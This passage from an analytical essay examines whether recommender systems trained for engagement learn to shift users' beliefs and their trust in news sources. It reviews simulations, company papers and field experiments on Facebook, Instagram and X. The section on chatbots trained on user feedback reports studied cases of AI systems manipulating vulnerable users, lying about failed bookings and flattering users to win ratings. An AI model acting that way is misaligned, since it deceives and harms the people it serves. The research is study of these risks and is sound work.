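Kasirzadeh and Evans are pessimistic about quick fixes. They object to the proposal, described earlier, to reward a system for the clicks it would get if users kept their original interests, because people also change without the system's influence. Someone who takes up politics after starting university would still get very few political posts, because the system would be relying on their old interests. A better version would have to estimate how that person's interests would have developed without the system.

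### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tried to make such estimates in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulation closely follows Russell's argument about predictable users. It represents each user's preference and each item as a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

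The simulated users expect future feeds to look like whatever is most common in the current one, and they drift towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy. Nearly all of them start with preferences at around 130°. When shown a random feed, they drift mostly towards 80°. But users with preferences at 270° choose more consistently than other users, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards 270°.

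Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over many steps. Both moved users towards 270°, and the long-horizon one moved them much further. To judge these shifts, the researchers scored the items users had chosen by how engaging they would have been under the preferences users started with, and under those they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers call these baselines "safe shifts", meaning changes that a designer is prepared to trust. They then trained two more recommenders whose reward gave equal weight to actual engagement and to both baseline scores.

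| Recommender | Actual engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that, overall, they would have gotten no value from at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut the system's engagement by about 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic recommender got. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company would probably disagree. Because the penalty directly rewards high baseline scores, the improvement in those scores shows that training worked as designed but doesn't show that users were better off.

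A real platform can't directly observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them. It learned to predict a user's next choice from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, and could then imitate users' responses to a new recommender before deployment. The researchers trained two long-horizon systems entirely on these imitation users and tested them on the original simulated users. The system trained without the penalty had a combined score of 3.36, and the one trained with it scored 15.52. The model ranked the two systems correctly but estimated the more harmful one's score at 7.17, about twice its score in the test.

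A baseline for trust would be hard to choose. If the baseline is a user's initial trust in a newspaper, the penalty will discourage the system from showing good evidence that the paper invented a story. Using a random feed as the baseline avoids that problem, but the baseline then depends on what people happen to post. If creators have filled a platform with attacks on newspapers, a random feed will also lower trust, and the penalty won't apply to that loss.

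Using this penalty to protect trust has another problem. The penalty compares how much users would enjoy the items they chose, so it detects only changes in taste for what is in the feed. If someone stopped visiting a newspaper's website but still liked the same posts as before, their scores under both baselines would be as high as ever, and the penalty would miss the change.

### Chatbots trained to win approval

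More recent experiments use language models, which can write whatever earns a reward instead of choosing from existing posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with safety-trained models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

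In one setting, users asked for advice about a temptation such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them would rate a chatbot highly for encouraging them to give in, and the background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else normal advice. It still learned this when the descriptions distinguished the two groups in some other way.

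If a feed did something similar with trust, the average effect could hide large changes in a few users. If trust fell by 20 percentage points among 2% of users, average trust would fall by only 0.4 points, which most surveys could not detect. But the feed would need some sign of which users were susceptible, and enough suitable posts to show them.

Williams and colleagues also found that the obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. When another model removed bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of travelling. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment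 Under On-Policy RL*, a 2026 successor with a similar therapy setting, reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the environment.

These results give some support to the view that short-term rewards are enough for a system to learn to influence users. Most of the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations with only one or two exchanges. In one, the chatbot could improve its next rating by persuading an undecided user to try something harmful, and it learned to do this by leaving out the drawbacks. Extending the horizon to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments do not show that.

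Language models can also stand in for the creators who supply a feed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write social media posts about news articles and trained them on the posts that a simulated audience of 20 characters preferred. With the more elaborate of two training methods, a Qwen model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is the paper's headline increase of 188.6%. A Llama model trained the same way won 52.4% of its contests, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competing for an audience can therefore encourage falsehood, but it is hard to say how often from two models with opposite results. El and Zou checked their simulated audience against real people only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

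*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots in production, also provides some evidence. It built models that predict whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation, but it does not use these predictions directly as rewards for RL, because a chatbot could exploit them. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictions favor flattery. The project uses them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This suggests that real feedback is exploitable too, and that a company can notice the problem and limit it.

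The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes human approval as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour and says that models trained on it sometimes pander to users. But a model can pander to users without changing them, so this is weaker evidence that a system will learn to alter their beliefs.

### What carries over to a feed

The simulations show that systems trained with standard methods can learn to influence people without being instructed to and without having a concept of belief. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had only a tally of recommendations and clicks, and it learned a strategy that many people would call manipulative. Krueger and colleagues' results also mean that calling a system myopic doesn't rule this out, because how a company selects among its models matters too.

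The size of the effect does not carry over to real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system had three sources to choose from, and every partisan user reacted to the opposing side in the same way. The system could also restart with the same users as often as training required. A platform chooses among millions of posts, can't return a person to their original state, and is only one of many influences on them. The earlier objection that small effects disappear in noisy data therefore remains unresolved. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and Krueger and colleagues say that users in their feed change "by construction".

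Language models make simulated users more lifelike, but not necessarily more accurate. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated people talking to chatbots. Real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots, while simulated users were more so. In real conversations, flattery by one side tended to increase flattery by the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. A system trained on simulated users might therefore learn a strategy that fails with real people, or miss one that would work.

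*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) argues that modelling choices strongly affect the results of recommender simulations in general. These experiments are therefore best read as showing that if users change in a certain way, a certain kind of system can learn to exploit it. Only evidence about real users can establish whether they do change that way.

### Adding trust in an outside source

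None of these simulations includes trust in outside sources. The users in Krueger and colleagues' simulation have interests and loyalty to the feed, those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's have three click rates, and those in Carroll and colleagues' have preferences and expectations about future feeds. Some users in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting trust the chatbot too much, but the chatbot is the system itself, not an outside source.

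The closest model is in *Trustworthy Misinformation Mitigation with Soft Information Nudging* (2019), which proposes a news recommender that gradually leads readers towards more reliable sources. The paper includes a simulated calculation of trust, which it describes as probably much simpler than real trust. But the recommender's objective is news quality, so the model can't show whether training for engagement would lower trust.

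To test that, a simulated user would need a trust variable that posts can change and that affects where the user goes for news. A minimal version has two equations. Let *T* be the user's trust in a newspaper, *T*₀ its usual level, and *a* equal 1 on days when the feed shows an attack on the paper and 0 otherwise:

*T*(tomorrow) = *T*(today) + *k*[*T*₀ − *T*(today)] − *d* × *a*

feed's share of news visits = 0.40 + *c*[*T*₀ − *T*(today)]

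One attack lowers the user's trust in the newspaper by *d*, and the user regains a fraction *k* of the remaining lost trust each day, so the daily losses add up to *d*/*k*. Let *c* be how strongly distrust moves the user from the newspaper to the feed. If the user looks for news once a day, the feed gains *cd*/*k* visits in total.

Suppose an attack lowers trust by one percentage point, each lost point moves one percentage point of news visits to the feed, and each visit brings 0.30 clicks. Showing the attack loses the feed 0.05 clicks today, as in the earlier example. If 5% of the lost trust returns each day, the feed gains 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 visits in total, or 0.06 clicks, which is more than it lost. If 10% returns each day, the feed gains only 0.03 clicks, which is less than it lost. A long-horizon recommender would learn to show the attack in the first case but not in the second, although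 the attack lowers trust by the same amount on the first day in both.

The recovery rate may depend on trust, because people who have given up on a newspaper can't notice when it gets things right. Suppose trust recovers by 10% a day among people who still read the paper and by 2% a day among those who have stopped. An attack shown to someone in the second group would then bring the feed 0.15 clicks, three times as many as the feed gives up by showing it. The system would have an incentive to concentrate attacks on people who had stopped reading the paper, and their distrust would come to resemble the distrust in Nguyen's echo chambers.

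Researchers would have to estimate *c*, *d* and *k* from data on real people. Clicks inside the feed don't separate distrust from boredom, so researchers would also need surveys of trust and records of visits to the newspaper itself. They could then apply a test that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose for influence in general, by training a second recommender in a world where recommendations can't change users. Here that means setting *d* to zero. If the original recommender shows more attacks on the press than the second, it has learned to benefit from distrust.

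## Whether deployed recommenders plan ahead

A deployed feed can learn to benefit from users' distrust of outside sources only if the way its company builds it rewards later visits. The public evidence is mostly engineers' papers, which tend to describe successful tests, and the ranking code that X has published. Several companies have trained recommenders to account for users' later behaviour. X's formula probably doesn't account for it, but a company can also reward later visits by comparing versions of a feed and choosing the one that brings more people back.

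### Facebook and YouTube

One of the most detailed early accounts concerns Facebook's push notifications rather than its feed. Facebook used to filter notifications with a weighted score much like X's. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that this score missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send a notification. Facebook replaced the score with an RL system for some notifications.

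For each possible alert, the new system estimates the total later reward if it sends the alert, Q(send), and if it doesn't, Q(drop). The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each alert. The system sends the alert only if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. If someone was about to open the app anyway, both values are high and the alert adds little, although a system that predicts clicks would rate it highly. Facebook tuned the threshold to send about as many alerts as the old system, so the rise in activity presumably didn't come from sending more. A similar system, for people who run Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly measures.

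*Horizon* also includes a tool that checks whether RL suits a problem. The tool looks for a user feature that the system's actions change and that predicts reward. If there isn't one, planning ahead gains nothing. The same check could be run on a feed if the features included a survey measure of trust in newspapers. It would test whether the feed changes trust and whether trust changes engagement, the two most disputed parts of Chaslot's chain. But it would find only patterns in logged data, which might have other causes, and Gauci and colleagues don't describe using it this way.

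YouTube's published work deals with the recommendations themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) observes that most practical recommenders of the time estimated only immediate engagement. It describes a method for estimating the long-term value of a set of suggested videos, which adds up engagement over a limited number of days and gives less weight to visits further apart. The researchers tested it live on YouTube. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, later deployed by YouTube, that uses predictions of short-term behaviour to arrange videos so as to maximise long-term satisfaction.

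YouTube has therefore documented a long-horizon objective. Whether it is the one Chaslot feared depends on how much "satisfaction" is measured by viewing time and how much by viewers' survey answers.

### Training for return visits

The most explicit recent work on retention, meaning whether users come back, comes from short-video companies. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an RL system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that estimates the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024 the company gave it to 20% of users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

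The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and equates it with millions of extra active users. That estimate looks too high, since *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on Kuaishou's search engine, puts the app's daily users at over 400 million, and 0.02% of that is about 80,000. But the company evidently cares about very small changes. A system that rewards lasting ties between viewers and creators could also reward attaching a viewer to a commentator who attacks the press, even if the viewer keeps watching for reasons other than the commentator's opinions.

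Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, trains its recommender for a narrower kind of return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict whether a user will come back to a saved Pin on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with the larger gains on the seven-day measure. This method doesn't require RL, because a system can learn to predict next week's behaviour the same way it predicts the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several such signals, because no single one fully captures a user's long-term value.

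Recommenders trained with RL can have short horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) compared an RL system with one that chose each video for its immediate payoff, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The RL system increased watches by 8.85%, but it was optimising a single session, so it got no reward for bringing someone back next month. Such a system could still gain from users' distrust of outside sources if they would otherwise leave the app to check a story, though the effect would have to occur within minutes.

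### What X's score counts

X has published far more detail about its ranking formula than these companies have about theirs. By August 2026 X's model was making about sixty predictions for each post, up from fifteen in January, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the updated code. One prediction is how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. Each second has a weight of 0.004, so a predicted minute adds 0.24 to the score, about half as much as a like predicted with 100% probability.

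*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's post, lists twenty of the August weights. They cover actions such as replying, opening a link, muting the author and reporting the post, which has the largest weight, at −234. None covers whether the user opens X the next day. The closest is the weight for following the author, since a follow can change someone's feed for years, but the formula counts only the predicted tap. One of the roughly forty other predictions could cover return visits, though neither account of the code mentions one.

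The adjustments made after the sum also have short-term aims. One lifts a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being noticed. An optional setting, off by default, would choose that post by its likely rate of likes.

Even so, later visits may influence the weights. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how engineers set the weights on play time, likes, shares and comments on a short-video platform by analysing how each response related to the time users later spent in the app. Suppose each reply is associated with 0.05 extra visits the next week and each like with 0.005. A company could then give replies ten times the weight of likes, and a formula that predicts only immediate responses would favour posts that bring people back. But the replies might not cause the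 extra visits, because people who argue with journalists every day may be heavy users for other reasons.

X's weights for replies and likes happen to have the same ratio, 5 to 0.5, but this doesn't show how X chose them. According to a comment in the code, the weights depend partly on how much X values each action and partly on how rare it is. Li and Gao point out that the reply weight fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in August 2026. X may have lowered it after finding that arguments drive people away, or for an entirely different reason.

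Published code also leaves out much of what determines a feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined X's 2025 release and found thirteen places where running code depended on something the release omitted. All thirty ranking weights had a default of zero, and the values X used could differ between groups of users in an experiment. An optional setting randomly scaled the weights for each user each day. X could use such variation to learn how different weights affect later visits, although the audit doesn't establish the purpose of the variation.

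The August 2026 release supplied the missing weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that outsiders can run the ranker. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that X withheld the trained model's live parameters and the method for building a user's history. Outsiders can therefore study the formula, but they can't reproduce what a particular person sees or confirm that X runs the published code.

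### Choosing the version that brings people back

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its software and compares what they do. Users generally stay in the same group for weeks. If one version changes its users in the first week in a way that leads them to visit more in the third, those extra visits count in its favor, even if its ranking model predicts only the next click. Selection had the same effect on the myopic learners in the earlier simulated game.

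*Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that predicts immediate actions, including the moment in a video at which someone will press "like". Engineers used these predictions to change the ranking, for instance by favouring videos that attract likes late in playback. They ran month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users in each group. A seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.162%, which the paper equates with roughly a million more daily users. The model did not have to predict retention, because the engineers could measure which ranking changes raised it.

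Companies can automate part of this search. Horizon uses old logs to estimate how much reward a new model would have earned, and Gauci and colleagues suggest trying many settings and keeping those with the best estimates. Whether this favours models that change users depends on the reward. If the reward counts only today's clicks, selecting for it doesn't make the system optimise for later clicks, however many models are compared.

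The papers show that companies measure retention in these tests, but not how much it counts in the final decision. A version might raise retention but lose advertising revenue, or do well on both but worry the staff responsible for news quality. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts on recommender systems, calls on platforms to publish the measures they use to assess their product teams. Those measures could reveal more about how far ahead a company really plans than its ranking formula does.

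KGI also wants platforms to optimise for users' long-term satisfaction and well-being. This is compatible with worrying about long horizons, because someone can return every day to a feed they would rather give up.

### Whether a loss of trust would affect the choice

A recommender can benefit from lowering trust without observing it, but a signal that tracks trust would help it learn which users respond most strongly. None of these systems is known to receive survey answers about newspapers or records of visits to newspaper websites. They do have indirect evidence, such as whether someone opens newspaper links, replies angrily to journalists or watches videos attacking journalists.

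X's formula gives opening a link a weight of 0.2, which slightly favours posts whose links people want to read, and these may include newspaper articles. Bekavac and Mayer also found code that could label posts as left, right or neutral and log how many of each a viewer received. Nothing in the 2025 release used the label for ranking, and the logging was off by default. Political leaning is also a poor measure of trust, since two conservatives can differ in how much they trust the same newspaper.

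A rough calculation suggests that a small drop in users' trust in outside sources could affect the result of an A/B test. Suppose users open an app an average of 100 times a month and look for news elsewhere ten times. A new version lowers their trust in newspapers by one percentage point, and each lost point moves 1% of those ten occasions to the app. Visits to the app then rise by 0.1 per user per month, or 0.1%. If monthly visits have a standard deviation of 60 across users, a test with 12 million people in each group has a standard error of about 0.024% of average visits, so the company would probably detect the gain.

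A detectable gain doesn't always decide which version wins, because versions differ in many ways. If the other differences together typically change visits by 0.1%, the version that lowers trust wins about 84% of the time. If the trust effect is only 0.02%, it wins about 58% of the time. One such choice hardly matters, but a company that makes hundreds could drift towards versions that lower trust without anyone realizing why.

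This requires that candidate versions affect trust differently and that the company's metrics capture the difference. Weekly retention would miss most of it, since an extra visit by someone who already opens the app every day doesn't change the number of people who return. A month-long test would also miss visits gained later in the year.

The table applies the same questions to the main systems. It includes Instagram for comparison because Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes predictions of what a user is most likely to engage with but gives no time horizon.

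| System | Does the objective count later visits? | What could track outside trust? | Could an effect on trust influence selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Documented: it counts later activity | Unknown: the full list of features is unpublished | Inferred: hardly, as it only sends or drops alerts |
| YouTube, 2019–2024 | Documented: long-term engagement in tests, then long-term satisfaction in deployment | Inferred: viewing history, including videos about the press | Unknown |
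| Kuaishou, 2024–2026 | Documented: lasting viewer–creator value, with retention measured in tests | Inferred: which commentators someone watches | Unknown, though the company values gains of 0.02% |
| Pinterest, 2025 | Documented: returns to saved Pins within a week | Inferred: very little | Inferred: unlikely |
| X, August 2026 | Documented: not in the twenty listed weights. Unknown: other predictions and test criteria | Inferred: opened links and replies to journalists | Unknown |
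| Instagram | Unknown | Inferred: responses to news accounts | Unknown |

A platform could fill in much of the last column cheaply by adding a question about trust in newspapers to the A/B tests it already runs. If trust ratings on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points between people, then with 10,000 users answering in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. That would give the test a good chance of detecting a one-point fall. X could ask the question in the survey that, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, its code occasionally places twelfth in the feed.

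## Whether feeds change beliefs and the sources people follow

Platforms keep most of their A/B tests private, but outside researchers have run large randomised experiments on feeds, some with a company's help and some without. The results seem to conflict. When researchers removed ranking from Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020, users' political attitudes hardly changed. When others added ranking to X users' feeds in 2023, some opinions shifted to the right within seven weeks. These experiments mostly covered politics and only occasionally measured trust in news sources, so they are better evidence of how feeds affect beliefs and the accounts people follow than of how feeds affect trust.

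### Taking the ranking away

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with university researchers on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. In one of these experiments, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. The three-month study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

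People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the ranked feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained less abuse and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in belief polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

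The changes in content may have offset each other. More posts from untrustworthy sources could increase polarisation while less abuse reduces it, so a null result for the whole package doesn't show that each change is harmless. Other experiments in the series changed one thing at a time and also found no effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and detected no effect on polarisation.

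The most recent paper from the series, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that removed about 70% of people's exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes. But a small minority of users saw most of this material, so the average user already saw little of it. A large change in that minority's attitudes could therefore go undetected in the average, as in the earlier example of trust falling among 2% of users.

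All these results also describe Facebook in 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook's ranking later made news less visible, so switching to a chronological feed today might have a different effect on what a user sees.

### Leaving the platform altogether

A chronological feed still shows people the accounts they follow. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) instead paid people to stop using the platform. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on it. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks. The study therefore compares the two groups over the last five weeks.

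Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations (SD) among people who left either platform, but neither fall was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. For belief polarisation, the study rules out changes of more than 0.04 SD in either direction. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced belief polarisation by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one platform matters less in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics elsewhere.

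Beliefs about particular events did change. People who left Facebook became 0.098 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. They also became less likely to believe three false claims, including that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast in the election. Their overall ability to spot misinformation rose by 0.042 SD, but this was not statistically significant after the correction. People had apparently been learning both news and falsehoods from Facebook.

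Few people who left Facebook replaced it with news outlets. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, two more on Instagram and one more on news apps. The comparison group spent 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left also said they got political information from online news outlets less often than before, perhaps because they had been reading those outlets' articles on Facebook.

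Of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited, only about 53,000 agreed to take part and were willing to leave Facebook for the money offered, so the participants were an unusual group. People more attached to the platform, and perhaps more influenced by it, may have refused.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already been using a ranked feed, so those experiments could test only the effect of removing it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both removing and introducing one. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, of whom 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Working without X's cooperation, the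 researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, so they slightly understate the effect of actually using that feed.

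| Measure at the end | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
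| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on made people more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, to object to the criminal investigations into Trump, and to think badly of the Ukrainian president. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21). The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

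Switching the ranking off did not significantly change any of these opinions. The estimated effect on the combined index was 0.017 SD, with a 95% range of about −0.03 to 0.06, calculated roughly from the published figures. If switching the ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate would have been around −0.12, so the difference in size between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

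Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty. People came to think differently about a few matters in the news without liking the other party any less. This agrees with the Meta results, but the polarisation index in those studies could miss a shift in opinion because it measures how far people lean towards their own party's position. If a feed moved Republicans and Democrats equally far to the right, Republicans would look more polarised and Democrats less, and the average would stay the same. Support for Trump, which Allcott and colleagues measured separately, is a better comparison. Leaving Facebook lowered his net vote by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1, just short of the study's threshold for significance. If that effect is real, Facebook too had been moving people slightly to the right.

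### What the ranked feed showed and whom people followed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Together they supplied about 268,000 posts from each kind of feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
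| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts from news organisations were 58% less frequent in the ranked feed, while posts from activists were 27% more frequent. Liberal and conservative news outlets both lost more than half their share of posts, with liberal outlets falling from 8.5% to 3.7% and conservative outlets from 3.2% to 1.3%.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a deployed recommender pushes outside sources out of view, but it doesn't show why. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News reports may attract fewer reactions than jokes and arguments, so a system that predicts only the next response could produce the same feed as one that had learned to keep users away from newspapers. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows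 X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), favours the simpler explanation. He thinks attitudes can change as a by-product when ranking by engagement amplifies political stories that are already prominent.

The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations. There was no such increase for liberal activists. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change whom people followed.

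Neither switch detectably changed how much people followed news outlets. People saw fewer news posts but kept following the outlets that wrote them, which in Nguyen's terms looks more like an epistemic bubble than an echo chamber. For people who switched to the ranked feed, the estimated change in following was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was about 0.15 SD either way. The study could therefore have missed a change as large as the 0.13 SD change in following political activists as a whole. People can also stop believing an outlet without unfollowing it.

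### Why switching off can miss what switching on did

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the accounts people start following. A ranked feed introduces users to accounts they didn't know, and they follow some of them. They keep following those accounts after the ranking is turned off.

Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, none of them activists, and each posts twice a day. The chronological feed then shows 100 posts a day, none from activists. In the ranked feed, 10 of every 100 posts come from activists, and the user follows five of those activists. If those five also post twice a day, the chronological feed now shows 110 posts a day, and 10 of them, or 9%, come from activists. An experiment that starts at this point compares 10% with 9% and finds almost no difference, although the user would never have seen the activists without the ranked feed.

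Something like this seems to have happened on X. At the end of the experiment, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, and 28% more from conservative activists, than those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. These figures come from the minority of participants who ran the browser extension, and the uncertainty is wide. The 60% difference corresponds to 9.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

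Other research suggests that follow lists are influential and hard to change. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that the accounts people follow strongly affect what they see on Twitter, even when a recommender is in use. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on people who followed misinformation accounts, found that nudges did not change whom they followed.

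But nobody in the X experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts because people who had just started using the ranked feed changed, while a different group who had just stopped using it did not change back. To observe persistence directly, researchers would have to give chronological users the ranked feed for some weeks, remove it for a random half, and survey everyone again months later.

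The deactivation experiment is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If followed accounts keep people's opinions in place, leaving Facebook should have some effect, because it removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving reduced polarisation in 2018 and may have reduced votes for Trump in 2020. But its effects on polarisation in 2020 were close to zero.

A belief can also outlast its cause. If a feed persuades someone that a newspaper lies, they don't start believing the newspaper again just because the attacks stop. They would need a reason to trust it, and in the earlier Bayesian example a distrusted source could do little to provide one. On this account, five weeks away from Facebook would change little even if years on Facebook had changed a great deal. This makes the theory hard to test, because finding no effect after people leave a feed is consistent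 with both a harmless feed and one that has done lasting damage. Evidence has to come from people who have not yet used the ranked feed, or have not used it for a long time.

### Whether the two groups of X users differed from the start

The asymmetry may also be due to differences between the two groups of users. X's default was the ranked feed, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. Perhaps they respond more to a change in what they read, and the ranking would never have affected the 76% on the ranked feed in the same way.

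The two groups differed somewhat. Chronological users were about a year and a half older on average, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). To test whether such differences could explain the results, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would be on the chronological feed, and found that responses differed by the feed people actually used, not by the feed predicted for them.

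These checks cover only what the survey recorded. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently when they lose it. This possibility limits how far the finding that the ranked feed changed chronological users' opinions applies to everyone else. It doesn't weaken the finding for chronological users themselves, because the experiment randomly selected which of them switched.

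In the first table, all three groups that had recently used the ranked feed gave similar answers on Zelensky, between 40.2% and 41.0%, compared with 33.4% for the group that stayed on the chronological feed. Opinions about policy priorities follow the same pattern. This would be expected if the ranking moves people to a certain level and they stay there. But people were not randomly assigned to their starting feeds, so the long-term users of the ranked feed might have held these opinions anyway.

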